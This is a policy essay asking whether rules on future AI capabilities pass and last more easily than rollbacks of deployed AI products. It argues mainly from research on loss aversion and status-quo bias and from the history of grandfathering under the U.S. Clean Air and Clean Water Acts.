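# Is It Easier to Regulate Future AI Capabilities Than to Restrict Deployed Ones?

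## The question and the reasons to expect a difference

Governments can limit artificial intelligence (AI) before a system exists, after people depend on it, or at some point in between. A future-capability rule binds only systems or abilities that nobody has yet built or released. A rollback removes or narrows something that people or firms already use. Many AI policy proposals assume that future-capability rules meet less resistance than rollbacks because they take nothing away from anybody. If that is true, lawmakers who worry about AI have good reason to focus on future systems and to act quickly. If it is false, they may be neglecting current products for an advantage that does not exist.

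*Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) analyses a clear example of a future-capability rule, a government approval process that developers would have to pass before creating superintelligent AI, meaning AI beyond general human intelligence. California's law SB 243 is a mild rollback. It requires disclosures and safety protocols for companion chatbots, which people talk to as they would to a friend, when the user is a minor. *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (Eguiluz, Laukyte and colleagues, 2025) mentions it alongside SB 53, a Californian law that puts obligations on developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time. SB 53 fits neither definition exactly because it covers both models already on sale and future ones.

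The politics of limiting an AI capability change as it moves through four stages from idea to product. In the first, nobody has invented the capability. In the second, a developer has built it but kept it in-house, so the developer's staff and investors know what they would lose under a ban, but hardly anyone else does. In the third, the developer releases it to a few testers or business customers. In the fourth, it is in wide use. Limits set in the first two stages are future-capability rules. Once even a few customers have the capability, a limit is a rollback, though perhaps a politically easy one. An advance ban is a prohibition that lawmakers adopt before the capability is in use.

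"Easier" can also mean several things. A rule may be easier to pass, meaning that a legislature, agency or treaty conference adopts it in binding form. It may be easier to make strict, so that firms have to do something they would not have done anyway. Or it may be easier to keep in force, without new exceptions, after somebody wants what it forbids. A rule can do well on one measure and badly on another. For example, a ban on something nobody wants may pass without a fight but change nobody's behavior and remain untested for decades. Once the capability arrives, the ban restricts something people could otherwise have, and it gains opponents it did not have when it passed.

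### People defend what they already have

American lawmakers have long regulated new things more strictly than existing ones. This is called vintage-differentiated regulation, because its strictness depends on when the regulated thing came into being. The most common form is grandfathering, which exempts whatever already exists when a rule takes effect. In *The Effects of Vintage-Differentiated Environmental Regulation*, Stavins (2005) found such rules in federal law on air, water and hazardous waste, and also in car safety standards, workplace safety law and building codes.

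Part of the reason is engineering, since it often costs less to put a pollution control into a new plant than to add one to an old plant. The rest is politics. Stavins cites Californian car owners who successfully fought a requirement to retrofit their cars in the 1960s. Future buyers had not organised in the same way, and could hardly have done so, because they did not yet know they would be buyers. The cost of a control is also less visible when it is included in the price of a new machine than when an owner gets a bill for retrofitting an old one. Some incumbents, meaning firms already in the market when lawmakers debate a rule, even welcome strict rules on new plants because they keep competitors out.

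The same reasoning applies fairly easily to AI. Someone who talks to a companion chatbot every evening knows what a ban would take away, and a million such people are easy to rally. But the vintage-differentiated laws are mainly evidence about whether rules can pass, and we can't tell from them whether the strict rules for new things would have passed without the exemption for existing ones.

Psychologists and economists have measured a similar reluctance in individuals. Loss aversion is the tendency to feel the loss of a thing more strongly than its gain. Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler (1991), in *Anomalies*, describe an experiment with 77 students at Simon Fraser University. The experimenters gave some students a coffee mug and asked what price they would sell it for. They offered others a choice between a mug and a sum of money. Both groups faced the same decision, but the median owner wanted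 $7.12 and the median chooser wanted $3.12.

The same article reports a survey of Californian electricity customers, which is closer to the case of a service in daily use. One group had a much more reliable supply than the other, and each group ranked six combinations of reliability and price. Among customers with the reliable supply, 60.2% ranked their present service first, and only 5.7% preferred the other group's service at a 30% discount. Among customers used to outages, 58.3% ranked their present service first, and 5.8% would have paid 30% more for the reliable one. Kahneman and colleagues concede that some may have learned to live with outages, but the effect on the politics of regulation would be much the same, because people who have never had a capability do not miss it. Kahneman and colleagues also expected loss aversion mainly in people who buy a thing to use it, and much less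 in those who hold it for resale. If so, it should be stronger in the users of an AI product than in the company that sells them access.

The size and prevalence of loss aversion are less settled than the textbook version suggests. Brown, Imai and colleagues (2024), in *Meta-analysis of Empirical Estimates of Loss Aversion*, pooled 607 estimates from 150 articles and found that losses weigh on average 1.955 times as much as equal gains. But much of the evidence comes from university students. Chapman, Snowberg and colleagues (2024), in *Looming Large or Seeming Small?*, ran three surveys of the American population, with 3,000 people in total and real payments. About half the respondents were loss tolerant, meaning that they accepted gambles with a possible loss and a negative expected value. Offered an even chance of winning $10 or losing $12, 60% of a representative sample took the bet,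 compared with 28% of students. These results do not overturn the mug and electricity findings, which concern giving things up rather than taking bets. They do make it unwise to assume that every user of a product will fight to keep it, though a rollback can fail even if only some users do.

### Uncertain winners, and owners who relied on the law

Opposition to change can also arise without loss aversion. Fernandez and Rodrik (1991), in *Resistance to Reform*, showed this for rational, risk-neutral voters, using trade liberalisation as their example. In a group of 100 voters, 40 work in a sector that a reform would help and 60 in a sector that it would hurt. If the reform passes, 20 of those 60 will switch sectors and gain as well. So 60 voters end up 0.2 better off and 40 end up 0.2 worse off, and if everyone knew in advance how they would fare, the reform would pass by 60 to 40.

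But the 60 voters in the threatened sector do not know which 20 of them will gain. Each calculates an expected result of (20 × 0.2 − 40 × 0.2) ÷ 60, a loss of about 0.067, and votes no. The reform fails by 60 to 40, although 60 voters would have gained from it.

Uncertainty can also lead voters to pass a reform that most of them will lose from. Suppose 90 voters start in the threatened sector, and 20 of them will gain 0.3 each while the other 70 will lose 0.067 each. Not knowing which group they are in, they each expect a small gain of about 0.015, so the reform passes. The 70 losers then discover their losses and can repeal it at the next vote. But if voters reject a reform, nobody finds out who would have gained or lost, so the electorate keeps rejecting it however often it votes. This difference in what people learn after a vote causes the bias towards the status quo.

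The argument applies fairly directly to a rollback. Many people might be better off if some widely used AI product shrank or disappeared, but few can know beforehand that they would be among them, and they learn nothing more if the bill fails. With a future capability, the new product is the change whose winners and losers nobody can identify, and voters might well reject it for the same reason if someone asked them. Usually nobody asks, because a company can release a model without a vote, and from then on the bias protects the product. The argument therefore favours early rules only where lawmakers make a decision before release.

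In the model, the outcome also depends on how many people hold each view, not how strongly they hold it. According to the paper, the result depends on there being no costless way, such as frictionless lobbying, to turn strong preferences into outcomes. Real lobbying is never frictionless, but it can let a firm with a great deal at stake outweigh many people with mild opinions.

Ciccone's 2004 comment, also titled *Resistance to Reform*, disputed the bias itself. Some workers who don't know their own costs will vote for a reform they would otherwise have opposed, pay to move to the favoured sector, and then vote to keep the reform because the money is already spent. Uncertainty can therefore produce a lasting reform that informed voters would have rejected. This matters most for durability, because firms that have reorganised around an early rule may come to defend it. Fernandez and Rodrik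 say businesses in South Korea, Taiwan, Chile and Turkey came to defend trade reforms that authoritarian governments had imposed on them. Users who have reorganised their work around a product will defend the product for the same reason.

Owners can also argue that tightening the law is unfair. They built or invested under the law as it stood, and a government that later makes it stricter is, in a phrase Stavins reports, "changing the rules of the game mid-stream". This reliance argument has long appealed to policymakers. Stavins points out that exempting existing owners looks less fair to a newcomer who has to meet the stricter standard while competing with them.

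A firm that has built nothing cannot easily claim that it relied on the existing rules, but it is unclear when reliance begins in AI development. Mark and Scher think that American due-process objections to an approval scheme would be negligible, but they still advise regulators to specify what "entitlement" a laboratory has to develop a model and when it begins. A rule on future capabilities upsets no one's legal expectations if the entitlement begins at release, but if it begins when a laboratory commits money to a training run, the laboratory has a claim before the model exists.

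### Collingridge's dilemma

The best-known account of the difference between early and late control comes from David Collingridge, a scholar of science and technology. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), he called it the dilemma of control. People can still change a technology in its early days, but "not enough can be known about its harmful social consequences" to justify doing so. Later they know enough, but "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow". Croy (1996) retells his example of the car in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*. In 1908 the car's design and use were easy to change, but nobody could have foreseen the air pollution or the trouble with leaded petrol. By the time Collingridge wrote, the harms were well known, but changing the car would have required changing many other things.

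This hardening is called lock-in, the growing difficulty of changing a technology or a rule once people have built on it. Collingridge traced it to interdependence among technologies, which develop around each other so that changing one requires changing many. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, adds a political cause. Groups with an interest in the technology's survival form around it and obstruct control just when its dangers have become clear. The car owners' victory in California is an example.

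Collingridge's dilemma only half supports the idea that early rules are easier. He argues that a technology is easy to change early on, but that people then lack the grounds for changing it. A legislature needs grounds, so an early rule could be easy to comply with and still fail to pass.

Croy objects that the choice is rarely so stark, because knowledge is a matter of degree. Nobody in 1908 could predict the car's effects, but someone considering the electric car in 1990 could forecast a good deal. The effects of AI systems that resemble their predecessors may likewise be easier to predict. Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (2018), remark that writers cite the dilemma far more often than they engage with the rest of Collingridge's work, much of which concerned how to reduce incumbents' control over technology, partly by keeping options open.

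### Why future-capability rules might be harder

Legislatures respond more reliably to injuries than to forecasts, and a capability that does not exist has injured no one. Mark and Scher want governments to act on AI in advance, but they acknowledge that governments have historically waited. The United States created its Federal Aviation Administration in response to a mid-air collision over the Grand Canyon in 1956. Congress passed the Dodd-Frank financial reforms only after unemployment had peaked at 10%. Eguiluz and colleagues cite thalidomide, which caused severe abnormalities in more than 10,000 babies and led Congress to require rigorous trials for new drugs. In that case, harm from one product led to a rule on later ones, so a rule on future AI capabilities could pass before they injure anyone if a related existing capability has done enough damage. Chesterman (2026), in *Architecture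 Without an Architect?*, argues that major change in global institutions requires a crisis, and he sees no consensus on AI that could replace one.

Without that consensus, opponents can call any early rule premature. The US government's 2025 AI Action Plan warned against smothering AI in bureaucracy "at this early stage". That objection is harder to make about a product that has drawn complaints for years.

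Rules for future capabilities are also harder to draft. California's legislators could point to existing companion chatbots, but a ban on superintelligence has to describe something nobody has seen, and a vague description is easy for opponents to attack and hard for courts to apply. Chesterman, reviewing a book by the legal scholar Matthijs Maas, reports Maas's doubts about bans on AI techniques, which tend to have both good and bad uses or to match no identifiable harm. Red lines have done better in the past, but they too require someone to specify the harm. Drafters can avoid a vague description by using a compute threshold, a quantity of training operations above which a rule applies to a model. But Carvão, Adler and colleagues (2026) warn in *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* that detailed mandates for new technologies can freeze early assumptions into law, and a threshold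 carries the same risk.

The most serious difference between AI and the older cases may be that the future product already has an owner. In the 1960s, nobody owned the cars that Californians would buy a decade later, and no one could speak for their buyers. The company building the next frontier model has lawyers, has probably raised money on the promise of that model, and may be worth far more for what it is about to build than for what it sells now. Carvão and colleagues recall the economist George Stigler's argument that firms with concentrated stakes influence rules more than scattered consumers do. Restricting a deployed model turns both the company and its customers against the rule. Customers are indifferent to a rule on future capabilities, but the company may fight it harder than it would fight a restriction on last year's model.

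When that fight begins probably depends on how close the capability is. Chesterman observes that technology companies increasingly accept regulation in theory but oppose every specific proposal. A company can easily endorse a limit on a capability decades away, but the same limit starts to look like a specific proposal once the company's next model might cross it.

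## The Clean Air Act: strict rules for new power plants, exemptions for old ones

American air pollution law offers the longest record of strict rules for things not yet built. The Clean Air Act of 1970 set tough federal limits for future power plants and factories, and left most existing ones to the states. Congress kept this division when it amended the Act in 1977 and 1990, so there are now more than fifty years of effects to study. The effects are clearest in coal-fired power plants, which for decades emitted most of the country's sulfur dioxide, a gas that damages lungs and contributes to acid rain.

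### What Congress required of new plants and old ones

The 1970 Act required the newly created Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to set national air quality standards and each state to write a plan for meeting them. A state plan could restrict any plant, old or new. New plants also had to meet federal emission limits, which EPA based on the best technology that already worked. *Billboards and Big Utilities* (Varadarajan 2003) attributes this difference in treatment partly to politics and largely to a constitutional worry that forcing an old plant to install expensive equipment might amount to taking private property, for which the Fifth Amendment requires compensation.

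The drafters foresaw one way to abuse the exemption. A plant counted as new if work on it began after EPA proposed a limit, even if the limit was not yet final. Otherwise companies could have started building between the proposal and the final rule and claimed the exemption for existing plants.

*Still your grandfather's boiler*, a 2022 working paper by Bialek, Gregory and colleagues, describes how the sulfur limits on new plants then became much stricter. From 1971, a new coal boiler above 73 megawatts could emit no more than 1.2 pounds of sulfur dioxide per million British thermal units of heat, a limit its owner could meet by buying low-sulfur coal. After the 1977 amendments, a large new utility boiler also had to remove up to 90% of the sulfur dioxide its coal would otherwise have released. In practice that meant installing a scrubber, a device that strips the gas from the exhaust. EPA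 later put the initial cost of one common type at $25m to $150m for a 100-megawatt boiler.

The 1977 amendments also created New Source Review, which requires a company to get a permit before it builds a large new source of pollution. In areas that met national air standards, a new plant had to use the best available control technology, and regulators could take its cost into account. In areas that violated the standards, a new plant had to achieve the lowest possible emission rate regardless of cost, and its owner had to secure matching cuts from other polluters. The process was also slow, with permits for new coal boilers taking an average of 496 days between 2002 and 2014.

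Unmodified old plants in clean areas were still regulated only by the states, whose rules were generally milder. Old plants in polluted areas had to adopt "reasonably available" controls, the least demanding category in the Act.

The exemption for old plants had a modification trigger, a clause that ends an exemption when the owner substantially changes the exempt thing. The statute defines a modification as "any physical change, or change in the method of operation" that increases a plant's emissions. EPA exempted small increases, and for sulfur dioxide the threshold was 40 tons a year, according to the National Research Council's *New Source Review for Stationary Sources of Air Pollution* (2006). An owner who rebuilt an old boiler in a way that raised its emissions beyond the exempt amount would therefore have to treat it as new.

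Congress expected the exemption to expire on its own, because people then thought a coal plant had a useful life of about 30 years. In a hearing on the 1977 provisions, Senator Howard Baker of Tennessee predicted that most of the 200 coal plants then over twenty years old would close within the next 5 to 20 years. On that reasoning, a plant built in 1970 would close by about 2000, and the trigger would apply to any owner who tried to keep it running much longer.

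More than 40% of the coal boilers running in 1977 were still running in 2018. Richard Revesz and Jack Lienke, two lawyers at New York University, write in The Regulatory Review's *The Tragic Flaw of the Clean Air Act* that by 2012, more than three-quarters of American coal-fired capacity had been in service for over 30 years, almost 40% for over 40 years and close to 20% for over 50.

### Who asked for stricter rules on newcomers

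The Californian motorists who defeated retrofits in the 1960s were protecting cars they already owned. Existing companies could also make money from rules on future plants, which gave them a further reason to prefer such rules. Economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock worked out the basic mechanism in 1975, and Stavins uses it to explain why firms want stricter rules for newcomers.

Suppose 100 identical factories sell a product for $50 a unit, which just covers their costs. The government caps each factory's pollution, and the only way to comply is to produce less. With less for sale, the price rises to $55. Each factory's cost per unit also rises, because it is running below its most efficient level, but only to $52. Each factory now makes a profit of $3 a unit.

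This profit attracts competitors, and if they can also produce for $52, new factories will open until it is gone. Existing firms keep the profit only if newcomers' costs are at least $3 a unit higher, and a stricter pollution standard for new factories imposes that extra cost. Stavins adds that firms with no plans to expand gain the most, since a company that wants to build more factories will have to meet the strict standard itself. According to Revesz and Lienke, the political result is that established firms accept the law, growing firms dislike it, and industry does not unite against it.

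It is hard to tell how much of the Clean Air Act this explains. Keohane, Revesz and Stavins found the theories compelling but conceded that nobody had yet verified them empirically (*The Positive Political Economy of Instrument Choice in Environmental Policy*, 1997). The theory also seems to fit steel or paper better than electricity. Most American utilities in the 1970s had a local monopoly and a regulated price, so they had less to fear from new competitors. The exemption was probably valuable to them mainly because it saved the cost of scrubbers.

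Eastern coal producers are a better-documented case, described in Bruce Ackerman and William Hassler's *Clean Coal/Dirty Air* (1981). Much eastern coal is high in sulfur, while western coal tends to be low in it. A new plant could meet the 1971 limit without a scrubber by burning western coal, which threatened eastern mines. The 1977 percentage requirement removed that advantage, because a plant had to cut most of its emissions whatever coal it burned, and once it had a scrubber it could use high-sulfur coal. Ackerman and Hassler argued that eastern producers and the miners' union had joined environmental groups in backing the rule.

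Existing interests thus lobbied hard over a rule that applied only to future plants, because those plants would be customers of mines that already existed and employed people. Their lobbying made the rule stricter than a simple emission limit, but the rule served the environment less well than it might have, since a new plant could have met the 1971 limit for much less money by burning clean coal without a scrubber.

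Regions also competed over future plants. EPA's first administrator decided that states did not have to stop clean air from getting dirtier, but the Sierra Club, an environmental organisation, sued and won in 1972. EPA set up a permit programme for areas with clean air in 1974, and Congress wrote it into law in 1977. Strict permits in these areas made it more expensive for industry to leave the old manufacturing cities of the North for the South and West. In 1985, the economist B. Peter Pashigian examined votes on the programme in the House of Representatives. Members from northern cities tended to support it, while members from the South, the West and the rural North tended to oppose it.

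Both sides in those votes had constituents with something at stake, even though nobody had built the new factories yet. But northern members could name mills that might close, while southern members could only point to jobs that might arrive. Stavins makes the same observation about any rule that may cause firms to relocate. Environmental groups often supported strict standards for new plants because the standards represented progress, at least symbolically.

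### How the exemption kept old plants running

A rule that exempts old plants gives their owners a reason to keep them running instead of replacing them, an effect economists call new-source bias.

Stavins uses a standard model of investment to show why rules on new machines keep old ones in use longer. A firm buys a machine if its yearly net revenue, minus upkeep, adds up over its lifetime to at least the purchase price, after allowing for interest. Upkeep rises with age, and in a competitive industry the firm scraps the machine when upkeep equals yearly net revenue before upkeep. A rule on new machines raises their purchase price, so firms will buy them only if net revenue rises too. Higher net revenue also makes it worth keeping old machines until their upkeep is higher, so the average machine in use gets older.

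An invented example shows how long the delay can be. An old power plant costs its owner $40m a year, and a new one would cost $37m a year including construction, so the owner replaces the old plant. Now suppose the government requires a scrubber costing $5m a year, on new plants only. A new plant would then cost $42m a year, so the owner keeps the old one until its annual cost rises to that amount. The rule delays replacement by 4 years if the old plant's cost rises by $0.5m a year, and by 20 years if it rises by only $0.1m a year.

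The effect on pollution depends on the same rate. Say the old plant emits 10 units a year, a new plant without a scrubber 6, and a new plant with one 1. Without the rule, the owner replaces the old plant at once, and the new one emits 6 units a year. With the rule, the old plant emits 10 units a year during the delay, and its replacement then emits 1 unit a year.

| Years after the rule | Total emissions without the rule | With the rule, if the old plant's costs rise $0.5m a year | With the rule, if they rise $0.1m a year |
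|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 24 | 40 | 40 |
| 7.2 | 43.2 | 43.2 | 72 |
| 20 | 120 | 56 | 200 |
| 36 | 216 | 72 | 216 |

If the old plant ages quickly, the rule begins to reduce total emissions after 7.2 years. If the plant ages slowly, the reductions begin only after 36 years, and until then the country's air would have been cleaner without the rule.

A stricter rule can lead to more total pollution than a milder one for a long time. Suppose that a better scrubber costs $7m a year and removes all pollution. With costs rising by $0.5m a year, the owner now waits 8 years and emits 80 units before switching. Total emissions fall below what they would have been with no rule after about 13 years, but take 44 years to fall below those under the milder rule. Stavins credits the economist Howard Gruenspecht with showing in the early 1980s that tougher standards for new equipment can increase total emissions.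 Gruenspecht was studying cars, which drivers keep for longer when new models are expensive.

If the rule applied to the old plant as well, the distortion would disappear. The old plant would cost at least $45m a year with a scrubber, against $42m for a new one, so the owner would replace it immediately. Compared with a rule that covers every plant, the exemption saves the owner $2m in the first year and less each year after that, for a total of $4m if the plant ages quickly and $20m if it ages slowly. The owners of the plants that most undermine the rule therefore gain the most from defending the exemption.

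The age of the real coal fleet is consistent with this model but does not prove it. Old plants might also have survived because engineers underestimated how long they could last, or because the electricity market gave owners little reason to build new ones. To separate these causes, researchers need to compare exempt boilers with similar ones that the rules covered.

In the working paper *Still Your Grandfather's Boiler*, Bialek-Gregory, Gregory and colleagues (2025) studied New Source Review and sulfur dioxide by comparing the retirement, running hours and emissions of exempt and covered boilers. They adjusted for the boilers' characteristics, their location and the year. It helped that the federal rules reached boilers of different sizes and uses at different dates. The researchers' record of every state's sulfur rules since 1970 also helped, because an exempt boiler in a strict state might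 still face heavy costs.

In the published results, the exemption lowered a boiler's chance of retiring in any given year by 2.4 percentage points, or 60%. This implies that about 4% of such boilers would have retired each year without the exemption, compared with 1.6% with it. Half of a group of boilers would close within 17 years at the higher rate and within 43 years at the lower one.

Exempt boilers also ran for about 1,150 more hours a year, or 48 days. This makes sense if scrubbers are expensive to run as well as to install, since a utility with both kinds of boiler will use the cheaper one more. Bialek-Gregory and colleagues estimate that the additional sulfur dioxide does up to $2.5bn of damage a year, using what they call conservative assumptions. They could not assign boilers to the two groups at random, so differences between old and new boilers that they did not adjust for may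 have affected the result. But the effect is large, and studies from 1988 and 1993, cited by Keohane and colleagues, also found that such rules delay the retirement of power plants.

### The lobbying that followed

A common defence of the exemption is that Congress overcame the opposition of existing plants' owners by giving them what they wanted in 1970, and got a strong law in return. Revesz and Lienke reply that companies keep lobbying after they get an exemption, because it is worth money every year and somebody may try to remove it. Congress had only moved the conflict from drafting the law to administering it.

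Much of the conflict since 1977 has been over which modifications make an old plant subject to the rules for new ones, because an owner who can renovate without triggering those rules can keep the exemption indefinitely. EPA exempts "routine maintenance, repair, and replacement", and the parties have argued for decades about what is routine. Replacing a few worn boiler tubes presumably is, but replacing most of a boiler's major parts over ten years might amount to building a new one.

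Two Senate bills in 1998 would have ended the exemption by bringing existing power plants under New Source Review. Patrick Leahy of Vermont proposed one, which would have given the plants ten years to comply, and Joseph Lieberman of Connecticut proposed the other. Electricity companies and their allies in Congress defeated both bills, Varadarajan writes. At the time, the old plants emitted about two-thirds of the country's sulfur dioxide.

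EPA then moved to loosen the rules. At the end of 2002 it exempted some kinds of projects and changed how owners calculated an increase in emissions, but a federal appeals court struck down parts of the change in 2005. In 2003 the agency decided to count some equipment replacements as routine maintenance. The courts suspended that rule before it took effect and threw it out in 2006.

Owners did better with a 2020 rule on how to add up a project's emissions. Suppose a renovation adds 60 tons of sulfur dioxide a year at one boiler and removes 30 tons at another. If the company counts only the increase, the project exceeds the 40-ton threshold and goes on to a second stage of review. The 2020 rule lets the company count both changes, so the net increase is 30 tons and the review ends. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) joined the case to defend the rule, and the appeals court upheld it in July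 2026.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *New Source Review Permitting Improvement Act* (2026) would weaken the trigger much more. A change to a plant would count as a modification only if it raised the maximum hourly emission rate above the highest rate achievable in the previous ten years. Many renovations make a plant more dependable without changing its hourly rate. If new parts let a boiler that emits 2 tons an hour run for 7,000 hours a year instead of 5,000, its annual emissions would rise from 10,000 tons to 14,000. That increase is a hundred times the current threshold, but under the bill the renovation would not count as a modification. The bill would also exempt most projects that improve reliability, even if they raise the hourly rate, unless EPA found that the increase would harm health or the environment.

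Established companies have pushed for changes like these. In September 2025, Mark Gebbia, an executive of the energy company Williams, asked a House subcommittee to reform New Source Review (*Statement of Mark Gebbia*, 2025). The National Association of Manufacturers urged committee members to approve the bill (NAM, *House Committee Advances Most Comprehensive CAA Revisions in 35 Years*). It passed the subcommittee 12–11 and the full committee 28–23, according to the tracker wtfvote.us. The law firm Baker Botts warned that narrow margins in Congress made the bill hard to enact.

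Owners of old plants have lost some of these disputes. Courts blocked two attempts to loosen the trigger, and the original definition of a modification was still law in 2026, almost fifty years after Congress applied it to New Source Review. But the owners have rarely needed to win, because most of the plants kept running during the disputes and the exemption stayed in place when a reform failed.

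### New plants acquire a lobby

The theory that politicians can safely regulate unbuilt plants depends on those plants having no defenders. By 2026 they had defenders, largely because technology companies wanted data centres quickly and needed power for them.

The rules had long forbidden companies to start permanent construction of a polluting plant before they had a permit. In May 2026, EPA's *Begin Actual Construction in the New Source Review (NSR) Preconstruction Permitting Program* proposed to apply the ban only to the parts that emit pollution. Before receiving a permit, a company could put up office buildings, pour concrete pads and many kinds of foundation, and lay pipes and cables to the site. EPA argued that this was the best reading of the statute, that it would help economic growth, and that it would protect the public as well as before, since companies would still need a permit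 to build the polluting equipment.

Eleven environmental and health organisations objected to the proposal in the Natural Resources Defense Council's *Joint Comments of Environmental and Public Health Groups* (2026). They pointed out that the Act forbids building a "major emitting facility", meaning the whole plant, without a permit. In polluted areas, regulators must also consider other sites before approving one, and they cannot do so fairly if the company has already spent millions of dollars on its preferred site. The groups said the proposal would reverse more than four decades of practice and speed up the construction of data centres and power plants.

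Their point about money already spent helps explain how rules for future things lose force. A half-built plant has workers, investors and a town expecting tax revenue, and all of them lose something if a regulator refuses the permit. The proposal would in effect give a company some of the political advantages of an existing plant before regulators had decided whether to allow it.

A broader bill would extend protection to plants after they get their permits. The House sent it to President Trump on 1 December 2026, according to Treisman (2026) in *House sends sweeping permitting bill that's split environmentalists to Trump's desk*. Supporters say it guarantees that "a permit holds once it's granted", in the words of ClearPath Action's *Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act (S. 5653)* (2026). A critic, Bookbinder (2026), in *Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act of 2026*,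 read the October text as permanently fixing the terms of every federal permit, so that no agency could make one more protective. If he is right, every project with a federal permit will be grandfathered against future rules.

### Passing, strictness and durability

The Senate passed its version of the Clean Air Act in 1970 without a vote against, and in 1977 Congress made the rules for new plants stricter. This seems to support the view that it is easier to regulate future plants than existing ones, but the votes covered the whole Act, including the exemption for old plants. Revesz and Lienke doubt that the exemption was necessary, because in 1972 Congress passed a Clean Water Act that set federal limits for existing polluters too. They do not think Congress should have held old plants to the new-plant standard immediately, but they suggest that each plant's exemption could have ended when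 the plant turned 30. That would have written into law what Senator Baker and others expected to happen anyway.

Varadarajan explains that local governments in the United States already use time limits like this in zoning. When a city rezones an area, it often cannot immediately close a business that no longer fits the rules without paying compensation. At first, cities let these businesses continue if they made no major changes, expecting them to disappear gradually. Many remained, partly because the new zoning kept competitors out. Some cities then gave owners a fixed period to recover their investment before they had to close, and courts have generally allowed this when the period was reasonable. Varadarajan proposed the same treatment for coal plants, which would also have addressed the constitutional concern behind the original exemption.

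The limits on new plants were strict in practice. According to the National Research Council, EPA estimated that the control technology it required in clean areas between 1997 and 2001 prevented 1.4 million tons of pollution a year, about 90% of it at new power plants. That estimate does not subtract the pollution from old plants that stayed open because the limits made new ones more expensive.

The rules on new plants have also lasted. Congress has never repealed them, and courts have blocked several attempts to weaken them. The exemption for old plants has lasted just as long, even though Congress expected it to fade within a generation. When Congress regulated sulfur dioxide from old plants in 1990, it used a separate trading system and left their exemption from New Source Review in place.

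How far this carries over to AI depends on how quickly exempt products become obsolete. Stavins notes that new-source bias does most harm where equipment wears out and becomes obsolete slowly, as power plants and buildings do. In the example above, if the old plant's costs rose by $5m a year, the scrubber rule would delay replacement by less than five months. AI models have so far become obsolete at closer to that speed, so exempting the ones already on sale might do little harm. The exemption would matter much more if a developer could keep improving an old model without losing the exemption, which depends on how lawmakers write the modification trigger.

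## Laws that bound existing polluters: water, sulfur dioxide and CFCs

Between 1972 and 1990, American lawmakers and regulators restricted the waste water of existing factories, the sulfur dioxide of existing power plants, and CFCs, which millions of households already used. Such restrictions would almost never happen if legislators could pass strict laws only by exempting whatever already exists. Opponents fought all these measures, and supporters made concessions to get them through.

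### The Clean Water Act: deadlines and sewage money

The Clean Water Act of 1972 required existing factories to cut their discharges by 1977 to what the "best practicable" technology could achieve. EPA set this limit by averaging the better-performing plants in each industry and checking that the industry as a whole could afford it. By 1983, factories had to match the best technology in use anywhere in their industry. The Regulatory Review's essay on the Clean Air Act describes this second standard as almost as strict as the one for new factories.

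The 1977 limits were milder but hard to escape. Reed (1982), in *Industry Effluent Limitations Program in Disarray as Congress Prepares for Debate*, explains that a factory could get a variance only by showing that it differed fundamentally from the rest of its industry. The Supreme Court did not accept being unable to afford compliance as grounds for a variance, so a factory had to meet the limits even if they put it out of business.

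Industry resisted these requirements. Andreen (2003), in *Evolution of Water Pollution Control*, recounts how the Senate passed its bill 86–0 in November 1971, after which the White House persuaded a House committee to reopen its hearings. Witnesses attacked the cost, and the committee rewrote the bill. It kept the earlier deadline, with possible extensions of up to two years, but the stricter, later limits would apply only if Congress passed another law to confirm them. The lobbyists thus had the most success against the most distant obligation, though Congress dropped that condition from the final Act.

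The House also raised federal grants for city sewage plants from $14bn in the Senate's bill to $18bn over three years, which gave members more money for their districts. Nixon (1972), in *Veto of the Federal Water Pollution Control Act Amendments of 1972*, objected to "extreme and needless overspending". Both chambers overrode him the next day, by 52–12 in the Senate and 247–23 in the House, according to Lazarus (2023).

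Congress did this for water in 1972 but had not done it for air in 1970. Oren (2016), in *Struggling for Context*, a reply to Revesz and Lienke, argues that the two cases were less alike than they suppose. Existing factories had no secure right to pollute water. An 1899 law, the Refuse Act, banned discharges into navigable waters without a permit, and in the 1960s the Supreme Court held that it covered industrial waste. Federal prosecutors brought 66 cases in seven months from October 1969. President Nixon then set up a permit programme, which received some 23,000 applications and issued 20 permits before a court halted it. Many companies were refusing to build treatment plants until they knew what the law would require. A new statute therefore gave them some certainty as well as added costs, and the argument that they had relied on the existing rules was unusually weak.

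Oren also points out that West Virginians chaired the Senate and House committees responsible for the 1970 air bill, and he doubts that they would have allowed federal limits on existing coal plants. The Senate committee, chaired by Jennings Randolph, also produced the water bill, which he presumably had less reason to resist because it threatened coal much less. Congress could regulate existing polluters, but not necessarily the ones whose product mattered most to a powerful chairman.

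The Clean Water Act's results were good, though less good than the fall in industry's direct discharges suggests. Those discharges of oxygen-consuming organic waste fell by 93% between 1973 and 1987, according to the first part of Andreen's *The Evolution of Water Pollution Control in the United States* (2003). Much of the fall came from factories sending their waste to city treatment plants instead, so the grants for those plants indirectly helped industry too. But the city plants cut their own discharges by 43% between 1972 and 1996 while taking in 35% more organic waste. Keiser and Shapiro's *Consequences of the Clean Water Act and the Demand for Water Quality* finds that the share of waters safe for fishing rose by 12 percentage points between 1972 and 2001. It also puts spending under the grant programme at $650bn and estimates that the grants raised house values by less than they cost.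 The Act largely left out runoff from farms and streets, which became the country's biggest source of water pollution.

The phase-in also had a drawback. Most factories met interim versions of the 1977 limits, but Congress amended the 1983 limits before they took effect. It strengthened the rules on toxic pollutants, relaxed those on ordinary pollutants and moved most deadlines to between 1984 and 1987. A court then rejected EPA's method for setting some of the new limits, and the agency withdrew them in 1982. Congress had also required the best available technology in 1972 for power plants' cooling-water intakes, which kill fish and other marine life, but EPA did not issue national standards for existing plants until 2004.

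The standards also fell behind technology once in place. The Environmental Integrity Project's *Despite Legal Requirement for Annual Reviews, 66% of EPA Standards for Industry* found that two-thirds of the agency's industrial water standards were more than 30 years old. The group campaigns for stricter standards, but the dates are public record.

### The Acid Rain Program: paying polluters in permits

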